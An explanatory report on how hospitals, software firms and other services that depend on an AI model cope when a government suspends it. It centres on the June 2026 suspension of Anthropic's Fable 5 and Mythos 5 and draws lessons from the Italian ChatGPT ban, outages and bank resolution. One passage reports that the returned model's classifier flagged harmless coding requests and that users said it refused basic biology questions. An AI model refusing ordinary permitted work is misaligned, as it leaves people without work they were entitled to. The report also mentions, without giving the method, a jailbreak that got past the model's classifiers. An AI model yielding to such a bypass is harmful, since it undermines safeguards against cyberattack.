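# Keeping dependent services running when an AI developer's models are suspended

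## What happens to dependent services when an AI model is suspended?

When an AI model is suspended, some or all of its users lose access to it, either because a public authority has ordered this or because the developer is responding to an order. The developer is the company that trained the model and controls access to it. Most businesses and public bodies build products and routines on a developer's model and pay to use it, rather than training their own. These dependent services stop or get worse when the model is suspended. Many users face delay and expense. For critical users, such as an ambulance dispatcher, an interruption could endanger life, safety or essential economic or public functions.

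The supervisor, the public authority that oversees a developer and can restrict it, has to weigh those losses whenever it considers suspending a model. This became a practical matter on 12 June 2026. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, received an export-control directive that evening and had to disable its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

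### The chain between a user and a model

A hospital clerk, for example, might load a family doctor's referral letter into a sorting application run by a software supplier. The application adds written instructions (the prompt) to the letter and sends both to an interface, usually called an API, that lets programs use a model. Computers in a data centre hold the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and use them to calculate an answer, such as "urgent". The application then displays the answer on the clerk's screen. The data centre often belongs to a cloud host, a different company from the model's developer.

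Real chains can have more links. In *Automating the triage of rheumatology outpatient referrals*, Roberts (2026) tested referral sorting in Australia with 23 models reached through OpenRouter, a reseller that offers many developers' models through one interface. Other links are hard to see from the end of the chain. *Total Recall*, a commentary on the June events by the research firm Forrester, advises companies to ask every software supplier which models its products contain, because a buyer who does not know this cannot tell which products will stop working when a model is suspended.

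Who loses service depends on whom the government's order covers. An order to the developer closes the developer's own interface, but copies of the model may also run elsewhere. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* distinguishes the platforms that Anthropic operates from those that partners operate, such as Amazon Bedrock, where the partner sets its own retirement dates, so a complete suspension has to bind the partners too. An order to a cloud host would affect every developer with models in its data centres. An order about end users can have the widest effect, even when it covers only some of them. The June directive covered only foreign nationals, but Anthropic had no way to sort customers by citizenship, so it shut everyone out.

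Some organisations depend on far fewer companies to keep a model running. If a hospital downloads a model whose weights are public and runs it on its own machines, no outside company can switch that copy off.

### Kinds of interruption

Suspension is one of several ways to lose a model. To the clerk they can look identical for the first few minutes.

| Interruption | Who decides | Notice to users | Can the model return? |
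|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension | A public authority, or a developer responding to its order | Possibly none | Yes, if the authority lifts the order |
| Seizure (an authority takes control of the model, its weights or the systems that run it) | A public authority | Probably none | The authority chooses, and may never turn it off |
| Throttling (fewer or slower answers) | Developer or cloud host, or an authority by order | Often none | It never fully leaves; normal speed can resume |
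| Restriction of one capability | Developer, or an authority by order | Varies | The model stays; the capability may come back |
| Planned retirement | Developer, or a partner for its own platform | Usually weeks to months | Seldom, though the weights may survive |
| Technical outage | Nobody | None | Yes, usually within hours |
| Insolvency | Owners, creditors, a court or a buyer | Uncertain | Only if someone pays to run it |

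Customers get the most warning when a model's retirement is planned. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model, after which requests to it fail. OpenAI sets a minimum of six months for generally available models and three for specialised variants, while preview models may be retired with about two weeks' notice. Its schedule nevertheless gives GPT-4o three months, from 14 October 2026 to 14 January 2027. OpenAI also reserves the right to retire models faster where safety or compliance requires it, which is the situation in a suspension.

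Users further removed from the developer may get less notice. DigitalOcean, a cloud host, emails its users 14 days before it retires a model, though it may adjust that period to the developer's schedule. Users of an application depend on its maker to pass the news on. For example, Make, an automation service, warned its customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that steps built on two older Claude models would fail after that date.

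A retired model can technically be brought back. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of its publicly released models and hopes to offer old ones again. It says it retires models because the cost and complexity of keeping them available grow roughly in proportion to the number of models. The same cost limits how many older versions a developer will keep ready to replace a suspended one.

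Technical outages are the most common reason an AI model suddenly becomes unavailable. On 3 September 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed within a few hours of each other. Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) gives a different stated cause for each: a routing error at OpenAI, an infrastructure fault at Anthropic, and an outage at a Memphis computing centre for Grok. Some Grok services were down for about three and a half hours. Nobody had confirmed a common cause. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) noted that morning that individual outages are frequent but simultaneous ones are unusual.

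They also seem to be getting more frequent. The measurement firm Ookla counted days on which users' problem reports about an AI service exceeded ten times that service's median. Advanced Television's *AI risk surface has shifted* (2026) reports that the count across four services rose from six in the first quarter of 2025 to 51 in the first quarter of 2026, with Claude accounting for 39 of the 51. The median covers the whole period, so a service that gained many users will have exceeded the threshold more easily towards the end, and part of the rise may reflect user growth rather than unreliability.

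Throttling and restriction leave the model running, and their effect depends on the use. A tool that sorts letters overnight would work almost as well if answers took five times as long, but a telephone assistant would become useless. According to Anthropic, many users found Fable 5's safeguards against cybersecurity misuse too broad. Such restrictions could remove most of a model's value for a security firm without affecting a hospital. Governments may also come to use throttling. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House in July 2026, would allow orders to slow a model down as well as shut it off, according to TechRepublic's *House Lawmakers Propose Mandatory Kill Switches for Frontier AI Systems* (2026).

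Insolvency differs from all of these because there may be nothing wrong with the model, but the company can no longer afford to run it. The danger is probably greater at small suppliers in the middle of the chain than at the largest developers. *What if the company running your AI gets sold?* (Friesen, 2026) reports a prediction by the research firm Gartner that most specialised AI suppliers will not survive on their own this decade. A buyer may keep the service going, change its terms or close it. If an authority seized a model and kept it running, users might hardly notice, but the authority would need computers and skilled staff as well as the weights.

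### A hospital without its model

This example uses an invented hospital and invented workload figures. The hospital's outpatient department receives 120 referral letters each working day. A tool built on a single model reads each letter and assigns it one of the five classes that Roberts used, defined by the longest safe wait: one day, seven days, one month, three months or twelve months. Such tools were rare in live use a few years ago. Lim Fung, Abdalla and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic literature review and narrative synthesis*, found ten relevant studies published up to February 2024, eight at the prototype stage and one in a working hospital.

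At ten one morning, a supervisor's order takes effect and the tool's requests start returning errors. About 15 letters arrive in the first hour. No patient has been harmed yet, since even the most urgent class allows a day. Much depends on how the supplier programmed the tool to handle errors. If unsorted letters go into a visible queue, the clerk telephones the supplier. If the tool files them as routine by default, a letter about giant cell arteritis, an inflammation of the arteries that can threaten sight, joins a twelve-month waiting list. The clerk will probably assume an ordinary fault and wait. Hospital staff interviewed for *Understanding Antecedents of Nurses' and Physicians' Workaround Behavior Regarding Hospital Information Systems* said they waited when their systems were down, then switched to paper and typed everything in after the shift. This works well enough in most outages.

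By the end of the first day, the supplier has learned that the cause is an order with no end date. The fallback, which is what a service switches to when its model is unavailable, is now specialists sorting the letters themselves. At five minutes a letter, 120 letters take ten hours that the specialists would otherwise spend in clinics. Their sorting is also an imperfect standard, since four rheumatologists who independently sorted Roberts's 20 test letters all chose the same class for only half of them.

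Hospitals have procedures for working without computers, but Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, describe these as often underprepared and associated with more medical error. After the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update in July 2024, they detected disruption at 759 of the 2,232 US hospitals for which they had data. Of the services whose recovery they timed, 58% were back within six hours and 8% took more than two days. A hospital that based its plans on that outage would be ready for a day or two of disruption, but the suspension of an AI model can last for weeks.

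After a month of 20 working days, 2,400 letters have arrived, which would take specialists 200 hours to read. If the hospital can find only half those hours and reads the letters in no particular order, 1,200 will remain unread. Some of those will be from the first day and belong to patients who should have been seen within the month, but nobody will know which ones.

By now the hospital needs a proper substitute. Scottish out-of-hours doctors' services had to find one in 2022, when a security outage took down their usual system, Adastra. According to *Adoption Strategies and Workarounds in the Evolution of Information Infrastructures*, staff had to learn TrakCare, a hospital system, after the health board and its vendor agreed to give them access. For the invented hospital, the obvious substitute is another model, and Roberts's results are fairly encouraging. Accuracy varied widely between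 models with a bare prompt. With a detailed prompt containing rules and worked examples, the variance between models fell 5.3-fold, and the best models matched the experts on 18 of 20 letters. A hospital that has put its sorting rules into the prompt can therefore switch models more easily than one that left the sorting to the old model without detailed rules. However, the test used only 20 constructed letters, and some models still placed patients in classes that were not urgent enough even with the detailed prompt. The hospital would want to run a larger trial on its own letters before trusting the replacement.

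### One version or every model

How quickly the hospital recovers depends a good deal on whether it has lost one version of a model or everything the developer makes. In June 2026, Anthropic's other models stayed available. In that situation, a supplier can switch models by changing the model's name in its software, and keep the same contract, account and terms for patient data.

Even this small move can break an application. Anthropic's newer models reject non-default values of "temperature", a setting that controls how much answers vary, so an application that relies on such values gets an error until a programmer changes the code. Customers who have fine-tuned a model (trained it further on their own examples) can lose more. OpenAI shuts down the fine-tuned version together with the model underneath it, and from January 2027 even active customers of its self-service programme will be unable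 to make new ones.

A service that loses all of a developer's models needs a new contract, new security and privacy reviews, different software connections and a full round of testing. The largest known case is the US Department of Defense, which designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in February 2026 after a dispute over limits on military use. A federal appeals court upheld the exclusion in September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), under secretary Emil Michael says that about 90% of the classified work had moved by then, and that the Pentagon's mistake was being "solely reliant on one model". The department had meant to finish by the end of August. The move took about two months longer because Claude was built into many systems, according to *美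 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean report that cites the BBC.

*Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, the technology chief of the defence contractor Palantir, told an interviewer the change had no operational impact. Sankar is not a neutral judge, since his company runs one of the systems that had to switch, but he may still be right. The Pentagon set its own timetable and kept the old models running while it brought in the new ones, which a hospital could not do if its supplier cut off service without warning.

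### The supervisor's problem

The more people depend on a model, the more it costs to stop it, however dangerous the model is. Suppose a supervisor stops a model only when the expected harm from leaving it running exceeds the harm from stopping it, and a stop costs each dependent service $10,000 on average. Stopping the model would cost $10 million with 1,000 dependent services and $1 billion with 100,000. A flaw with an expected harm of $100 million would therefore justify a stop in the first year, when few services use the model, but the same unrepaired flaw would no longer justify one after the number of services had grown to 100,000.

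The sum is too simple because some dangers also grow with use. A model that gives bad medical advice harms more people when more people ask it. But if the fear is that one attacker will get help with a weapon, or that the model will escape its developer's control, another million honest users may add little to *H* while they add a great deal to *S*.

The number of users has already come up in such disputes. In June, Anthropic objected mainly that the danger was slight, but also to the recall of a product "deployed to hundreds of millions of people". It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models through a fair legal process. *S* was probably low that time. Forrester judged that the suspension did little damage to businesses because few had built anything important on such new models, but warned that another suspension might come later in a model's life. Meanwhile, public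 services are adding to the dependence on AI. England's health service plans to offer an AI tool that directs patients to the right kind of care to all users of its app by April 2028, according to Pulse Today's *NHS England to speed up rollout of app AI triage tool*.

Good fallbacks should make a supervisor less tempted to practise forbearance, which means holding back despite having grounds to act, because they lower *S*. If the hospital can switch to a tested substitute by the afternoon, its patients are no longer much of a reason to leave a dangerous model running. But protection could also encourage forbearance if users come to expect that the model itself will stay on for their sake. They would then have less reason to prepare, and the developer would have an argument against every suspension.

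Banking has planned longer than any other field for closing firms that others depend on. When a bank fails, people who had no part in its losses may be unable to draw their wages or pay their suppliers. In 2008 governments rescued several large banks with public money, in large part because they had no safe way to close them. Many countries have since given authorities powers of resolution, which let them close or restructure a failing bank while its essential functions continue. They also require the largest banks to prepare plans for their own closure, known as living wills. The authority that closes a bank wants its payments to continue because they didn't cause the failure. AI can differ in this respect, since a supervisor may suspend a model because the service itself is dangerous.

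## What has happened when AI models were switched off?

Governments have seldom forced an AI model offline. Italy's data protection authority made ChatGPT unavailable in Italy for four weeks in 2023. The June 2026 order against Anthropic was the first government intervention to end general access to a model, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, an account of the dispute by the education company DeepLearning.AI. Economists have used the Italian ban and some technical outages to measure what people do without a model.

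### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. It released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor conversations and block requests that might help a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted organisations in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. Wingrove and Metz (2026) report in *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* that about 200 firms had access to Mythos through that programme in early June.

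Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors and hosts its models. While testing Fable 5, Amazon researchers found a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, write that the government's reaction began with a call on 11 June between White House officials and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy. The call was about something else, but Jassy mentioned the jailbreak, and the officials sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. At least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

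Herrera and Nolan, citing the Washington Post, write that the National Security Agency had pushed for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. Officials had also disliked the growing list of Mythos users, which included a South Korean telecommunications firm that they suspected of links to China.

Accounts of the next day differ. An administration official told Axios that the government spent hours early on Friday 12 June trying to get Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1pm Eastern Time giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21pm, and users had lost access by about 10pm.

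In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that it needed government approval before making either model available to anyone abroad, or to a foreign national anywhere. Violations could bring criminal and civil penalties. US export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country (a "deemed export"). A Canadian programmer working in Ohio would therefore have lost access, as would one in Toronto. So would Anthropic's own foreign staff, and *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) pointed out that the government might need some of those people to fix the problem it was worried about. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone and left its older ones running.

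The letter was an "is informed" letter, which lets the Commerce Department impose a licence requirement on one company immediately and privately, without seeking public comment. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau responsible for export controls, later told a House committee that such letters, unlike licence applications, do not need sign-off from other departments (S&P Global, 2026).

Lawyers disagreed about whether the department could use one here. Rozenshtein found the legal framework at least plausible on its face. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, is more doubtful. Under the export rules, a "release" has to reveal the technology itself, and someone who sends a prompt to Fable 5 sees only the answer, not the weights. The department could reply that a foreign laboratory might train its own model on enough of those answers, which is known as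 distillation. The essay counters that the rules already exclude compiled software from deemed exports, even though a patient engineer can sometimes recover the original code from it. Customers who lost access on the evening of 12 June could not wait for a court to settle the meaning of "release" before finding another model.

### How dangerous was the jailbreak?

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, gave the government's account the next day, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). He said a partner trusted by both sides had found a way through the guardrails separating the public model from the hacking abilities of Mythos. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and Amodei refused. Sacks said the government then acted reluctantly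 and wanted to lift the controls once Anthropic had fixed the problem. He considered anything that let users operate a cyberweapon serious by definition.

Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* describes a possible second worry, a suspicion that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos and might copy it by distillation. Anthropic told Semafor that the White House had not mentioned this when they discussed the jailbreak.

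Anthropic answered that the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read a body of code and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. After reviewing Amazon's report for two weeks, Anthropic added in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that in one case the model had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a vulnerability. When Anthropic gave other models the same tasks, several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. All eight models that it tried on the exploit could reproduce it, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Katie Moussouris, a security executive with whom Anthropic had shared Amazon's report, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions that defenders normally ask.

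These tests are good evidence that Amazon's demonstration gave an attacker nothing new, but weaker evidence about what else the same method might have extracted. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the result. The government has published no technical evidence. Kessler told Congress that the decision rested on an evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call". When asked who had done the evaluation, he named the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Anthropic says researchers at the centre have since tested both the old and the new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong.

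The government looks better in hindsight on one point, because a fix was possible in less than three weeks, though hardly in 90 minutes. During the suspension, Anthropic trained a new classifier that now blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of attempts. At first, officials reportedly demanded guardrails that nobody could bypass. No developer knows how to make a model immune to every jailbreak, so holding to that demand would have kept Fable 5 offline indefinitely.

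### How access came back

Senior technical staff from Anthropic were in Washington for talks by Sunday 14 June. Herrera and Nolan report that the talks had ended without agreement by Tuesday. The first relief came on 26 June, when Lutnick allowed Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of named organisations. The list included more than 100 US companies and federal agencies, according to Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026). In his letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time".

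The permission also covered the foreign employees of every organisation on the list. Anthropic now had to recognise approved organisations instead of establishing each user's nationality, which solved the problem that had shut everyone out two weeks earlier. Such a list works for a specialised security model with a few hundred corporate users but would be little use for a public chatbot.

The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

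| Who lost access on 12 June | What came back | When |
|---|---|---|
| Approved US organisations | Mythos 5 | From 26 June |
| Other Project Glasswing partners, in the US and abroad | Mythos 5 | Later; Anthropic was still discussing it with the government on 30 June |
| Anthropic's foreign employees | Mythos 5, then Fable 5 | Permitted from 26 June and 30 June |
| Users of Anthropic's own apps and interface | Fable 5 | 1 July |
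| Customers of the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds | Fable 5 | Soon after 1 July |

Fable 5 was public for a little over three days and then unavailable for 18. A customer on a cloud platform waited longer for access than one who bought directly from Anthropic, although the order ended for both at the same time.

The service also changed slightly when it returned. The weights were the same, but the new classifier flagged more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging, and passed them to the older Claude Opus 4.8. Some users complained within days that the model refused basic biology questions and did less coding than before. Under a new limit, subscribers could use Fable 5 for up to half of their weekly allowance until 7 July, after which they would have to buy credits. Anthropic later extended their access to 12 July.

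So the end of a suspension can create new work for a dependent service. A company that had tested its product on Fable 5 between 9 and 12 June could not assume that the results still held on 1 July. Zheng (2026), in *Claude Fable 5 access restored on AI Gateway*, advised customers of the web-hosting company Vercel to list other models to handle any requests that Fable 5 refused.

### What customers lost

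Many programmers reach models through gateway services such as OpenRouter. In June, these services could do little except tell customers about the suspension. Vercel's *Claude Fable 5 access suspended on AI Gateway* said that it did not know "if or when" the model would return, and that Anthropic's other models still worked. Netlify warned that requests to Fable 5 would fail until Anthropic restored access. GitHub, the site where many programmers store their code, removed the model from its Copilot assistant on 12 June but kept Claude Opus 4.8, Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 (GitHub, 2026).

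The clearest technical record is *Duo* (2026), an incident report dated 13 June from GitLab, another site for storing and working on code. It describes errors for everyone who had chosen Fable 5 in GitLab's chat assistant. The software did not switch them to another model automatically, though they could select one by hand. GitLab's engineers then removed Fable 5 from the system so that the failed requests stopped. GitLab filed the incident as "Severity 3". This was a small nuisance for someone at a screen, but a program running overnight has nobody to pick another model, so the lack of automatic switching could leave it producing errors until morning.

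LLM Gateway once suspended Fable 5 over what it called a usage-policy matter with Anthropic, separate from the export order. According to the company's *Claude Fable 5 Access Suspended*, direct requests got a clear error explaining that the model was no longer available, while automatic routing skipped Fable 5. A program that receives such an error can tell a withdrawal from a temporary fault and stop retrying.

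The strongest public claim of damage came from Legion, a start-up whose software drafts legal documents. It sued the US government on 23 June. According to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), Legion told the court that it had instantly lost "the latest tool at the centre of its development" and that the harm was "immediate, irreparable and existential". Gizmodo's *Someone Is Suing the U.S. For Making Them Go Without Anthropic’s Fable* is sceptical, noting that the tool had been public for just over three days.

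Legion was arguing for a court order and worded its claims accordingly. It is also hard to see how Legion fell behind its competitors, since Anthropic had withdrawn Fable 5 from them too. Legion would have had a better case if Anthropic had been able to carry out the directive as written, because some of Legion's developers, Canadians working in Canada, would have lost the model while rivals with only American staff kept it. A suspension that covers everyone does more total damage but spreads it more evenly among competitors.

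Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports that more than a hundred technology and security executives wrote to the administration on 14 June asking it to lift the restrictions, which they said had taken the best models away from the people who find and repair flaws. Camille Stewart Gloster, a former White House cyber official, said that many companies with Mythos were using it to look for vulnerabilities and test new defenses in the limited time before attackers had equally good tools.

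That harm is real, and it differs from the loss of a convenient product because a vulnerability that a defender fails to find in June is still there for an attacker in July. The size of the harm is unknown, since neither the letter nor the interviews say how many searches were abandoned or repairs delayed, and much of the work Gloster described was still experimental. Defenders could also keep using older models. If Anthropic's tests were right, those models could do some of the same work, which weakens both the executives' complaint and the government's reason for the order.

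Anthropic offered a partial refund to people who had upgraded their plans between 9 and 14 June if they cancelled by 20 June, according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Fable 5 Refund Window Closes June 20*. Subscribers had to decide without knowing whether the model would return, which it did 11 days after the deadline. A partial refund of a subscription does not compensate a business for a week spent building something on the model.

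Customers of other developers were affected too. Wingrove and Metz report that OpenAI, under pressure from the administration, first released GPT-5.6 only to government-approved partners. Its other customers kept everything they already used but had to wait for the new model.

### Why June was an easy test

As Forrester noted, few customers had built anything important on models this new. Many had probably used Opus 4.8 or a competing model the week before and still had the software for it. The case is therefore weak evidence of what would happen if a government suspended a model that had been running inside thousands of products for a year.

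Customers could also fall back on another Anthropic model. If the order had covered all of the company's models, they would have turned to rival developers at the same time, and nobody learned in June whether those companies had the capacity to serve them. The case also does not show whether a longer suspension would have harmed anyone. The most detailed reports of loss come from companies describing their own losses, usually while asking for the restrictions to end.

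Although the models had been on sale only briefly, the June suspension showed that access can end quickly and that people may know little about how long it will be suspended. Steptoe, a law firm, advised its clients not to depend on a single model for anything critical.

### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Better measurements exist for the 2023 suspension of ChatGPT in Italy, which involved older and weaker technology. On 31 March, Italy's data protection authority announced that OpenAI had to stop processing Italians' personal data, citing the lack of a legal basis for training on such data and the absence of age checks. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy, and restored it on 28 April after adding age checks and new privacy options.

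Unlike the June suspension, the ban gave economists a comparison group, because people in neighbouring countries still had ChatGPT when Italians lost it. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) tracked the hourly output of more than 8,000 professional programmers on GitHub in Italy and elsewhere in Europe. They compared the change in Italy after the announcement with the change in the other countries over the same days, so that they would not mistake a holiday or a slow week across Europe for an effect of the ban. Italian programmers' output fell by about half over the first two business days and then recovered.

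Part of the explanation seems to be that people found ways around the block. The two economists studied data on internet searches and on Tor, a network that hides its users' locations, and found a marked rise in Italians' use of tools for evading censorship. With such a tool, a person in Rome could appear to be connecting from Paris and keep using ChatGPT. The economists concluded that the disruption came partly from the time people spent getting around the block.

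The halving of output has not held up as a general result. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), by the same two economists, used daily data on the quantity and quality of code from more than 36,000 GitHub users. The effect depended on experience. Without ChatGPT, less experienced programmers in Italy briefly produced more code, and better code, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Perhaps beginners had been losing time on the chatbot's mistakes, which were frequent in early 2023, while experts knew which small jobs they could safely hand over. Models have improved so much since then that the gain for beginners may well have disappeared. The loss on routine tasks is more likely to have persisted, because people now hand over much more of that work.

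Bertomeu, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, found that during the ban, shares in Italian companies more exposed to generative AI returned about 9% less than shares in less exposed companies. Four weeks of lost work cannot explain a gap that large. A company worth 15 times its yearly profit would lose only about 0.6% of its value if it lost a whole month's profit. The gap makes sense only if investors expected longer or wider restrictions, or if something else was hurting the same companies at the time. The finding is still relevant to a supervisor because it suggests that the fear of further suspensions can cost businesses much more than the suspension itself.

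### What outages measure

Outages are frequent and unexpected, so researchers can compare the hours when a service was down with similar hours when it was up. In *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2025) made this comparison for the US stock market and found that trading volume fell during ChatGPT outages. It fell more for companies that had published news just before or during the outage. This is consistent with investors using ChatGPT to interpret news and trading less when it is unavailable.

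The study shows that people changed what they did within hours of losing the tool. It is weaker evidence of lost work, since an investor who postpones a trade until the afternoon may have lost nothing. Outages are also hard to use as experiments because heavy demand causes some of them, so a careless comparison could mix the effect of the outage with the effect of whatever was making people busy.

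A suspension interrupts service more completely than an ordinary fault like the one Fable 5 had on 16 July, two weeks after its return. GitHub's *Claude Fable 5 experiencing degraded performance* (2026) reports that the fault lasted about four and a half hours for Copilot users, with 1.4% of requests failing on average and 31% at the worst point. Most people who tried again would have got an answer, and users could avoid the problem by selecting Copilot's setting that chose a model automatically. During a suspension every request fails, so software that copes with faults by retrying would achieve nothing.

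During the June suspension, almost any other model would have worked as a fallback. On 3 September 2026, however, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all had outages, and a company that had arranged to switch from Claude to ChatGPT could have found both down. The overlap may have been a coincidence, but it showed that a fallback that relies on another large developer's online service protects against the loss of one developer and may fail when several have outages at once.

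### From hours to weeks

A short interruption mostly tests whether a service notices that its model is gone and can switch to an alternative. Both abilities are worth testing, and GitLab's experience in June suggests that even software companies have gaps there. The damage from a long interruption comes mostly from problems that take more than an afternoon to develop, such as the hypothetical hospital's backlog of unread letters.

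Scaling up the losses from a short interruption to estimate those from a long one can therefore give an answer that is too low or far too high. In the first Italian study, programmers' output had largely recovered within the week, but if the study had covered only two days, a reader might have concluded that a month without ChatGPT would halve output for the whole month. Much depends on whether people can adapt. Italians could do so unusually easily because ChatGPT was still running abroad and they could connect through another country. That was not possible with Fable 5 in June, because Anthropic had turned it off everywhere.

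Whether to wait or switch also depends on how long the model is expected to be gone. Suppose that moving a tool to another model would take 40 hours of work, and that a company loses four hours each day it goes without the tool. Waiting loses less time if the model returns within ten days, and switching at once loses less if it stays away longer. An ordinary outage almost always ends well before the tenth day, so waiting is usually sensible. But Fable 5 was gone for 18 days, so a company that waited throughout would have lost 72 hours, compared with 40 for switching at once.

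Few people could have known this at the time. On 18 June, an Anthropic executive told reporters in Seoul that the company was "very confident" of having the models back within days, but customers who believed him waited almost two more weeks. Sacks had said publicly that the controls would end once Anthropic fixed the jailbreak, but the directive had not explained the concern in detail. Also on 18 June, four members of Congress asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to restore access, on what timetable, and who would decide (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations to the “Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). A hospital or software company deciding whether to wait or switch needs the same information, and a supervisor can often provide at least some of it without weakening the suspension.

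## How does bank resolution keep services running while a bank is closed?

When an ordinary company goes bankrupt, its creditors usually wait while a court works out who gets what. A bank's creditors include everyone with money in an account, and most of them cannot wait. So in resolution, a public authority takes control of the bank and quickly decides what to keep, sell or close. The bank's owners and some of its lenders bear the losses.

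Governments wrote most of the rules for bank resolution after the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008. Lehman had not prepared for its own failure, which added to the disruption, according to the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, then set an international standard, *Key Attributes of Effective Resolution Regimes for Financial Institutions* (2024), whose main text has not changed since 2011. The FSB cannot bind those authorities, so each country has to write the standard into its own law. In the United States, section 165(d) of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires the largest banking groups to write plans for their own failure, known as living wills. In Britain, the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has detailed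 rules on keeping a failing bank's operations going.

### Choosing what must continue

Resolution protects only some of what a bank does. The FSB's *Guidance on Arrangements to Support Operational Continuity in Resolution* (2024) defines critical functions as activities that a bank performs for others and whose failure would disrupt services vital to the economy and to financial stability. Processing wages for a large share of a country's employers would probably qualify, but trading shares with the bank's own money probably would not, however profitable it was. Whether an activity is critical also depends on the bank's size and market share, so the same activity can be critical at one bank but not at another.

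The US rule for living wills, set out in eCFR's *Resolution Plans* (2019), uses a narrower test, under which an operation is critical if its failure would threaten US financial stability. Each large group has to design its own process for identifying these operations, which must consider the markets it works in, how important those markets are and how important the group is to them. The Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and takes charge of failed banks, review the operations at least every six years. They can add operations that a group left out, and the group can ask them to reconsider.

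This outside check is useful because a bank has reasons to list too few operations or too many. Each one listed adds planning work, but a bank that wanted to look indispensable might prefer a long list. AI developers would have similar motives. The American test would also be too narrow for AI, since it would miss services such as the hospital's referral sorting, whose failure could harm patients without disrupting the national economy.

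### Tracing what each function depends on

Suppose a bank processes wages for 40,000 employers. The payments staff work for the bank, a sister company runs the computers, and an outside supplier provides software that checks payments for fraud. That supplier rents machines from a cloud host. If the bank fails, the wages will stop if the staff leave for safer jobs, the sister company runs out of cash because all its customers belong to the failing group, or the software supplier cancels its contract.

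The FSB calls such supporting activities critical shared services, and operational continuity means keeping them running. The first step is to identify them. In *Ensuring operational continuity in resolution* (2021), which took effect in January 2023, the Prudential Regulation Authority expects a bank to record which functions each critical service supports, who provides it and from which country, its contract and price, and who owns the equipment, data and licences involved. The bank has to update these records at least once a year and be able to search them quickly, because an administrator who has never worked there may need to find the fraud-checking contract over a weekend.

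Software makes this harder because a supplier may depend on other suppliers that the bank has never dealt with. In a note added to its guidance in 2024, the FSB asked banks to identify the subcontractors they know are essential. It also acknowledged that when a few large companies dominate a market, banks may struggle to negotiate good terms or switch suppliers quickly. A company that uses AI through a reseller and a cloud host has much the same problem, usually with less bargaining power than a large bank.

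### Contracts and cash

Commercial contracts often allow a supplier to withdraw when its customer becomes insolvent. The FSB wants contracts for critical services to stay in force during resolution as long as the bank keeps paying. The supplier should not raise its prices merely because the bank has entered resolution. The contract should also allow a transfer to a new owner, and any business the group sells should be able to keep using the service for a reasonable time.

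Banks need these terms in writing because a resolution authority may have no legal power over an outside supplier, especially a foreign one. American law provides some of these protections directly. According to Mondaq's *SRTs in the Resolution of Failed Banks*, most of a failed bank's counterparties cannot terminate their contracts for 90 days without the FDIC's consent. The FDIC can enforce a contract even if it allows the other party to terminate on insolvency, and can transfer it to another bank without that party's consent. Derivatives and some other financial contracts follow different rules, with a much shorter delay.

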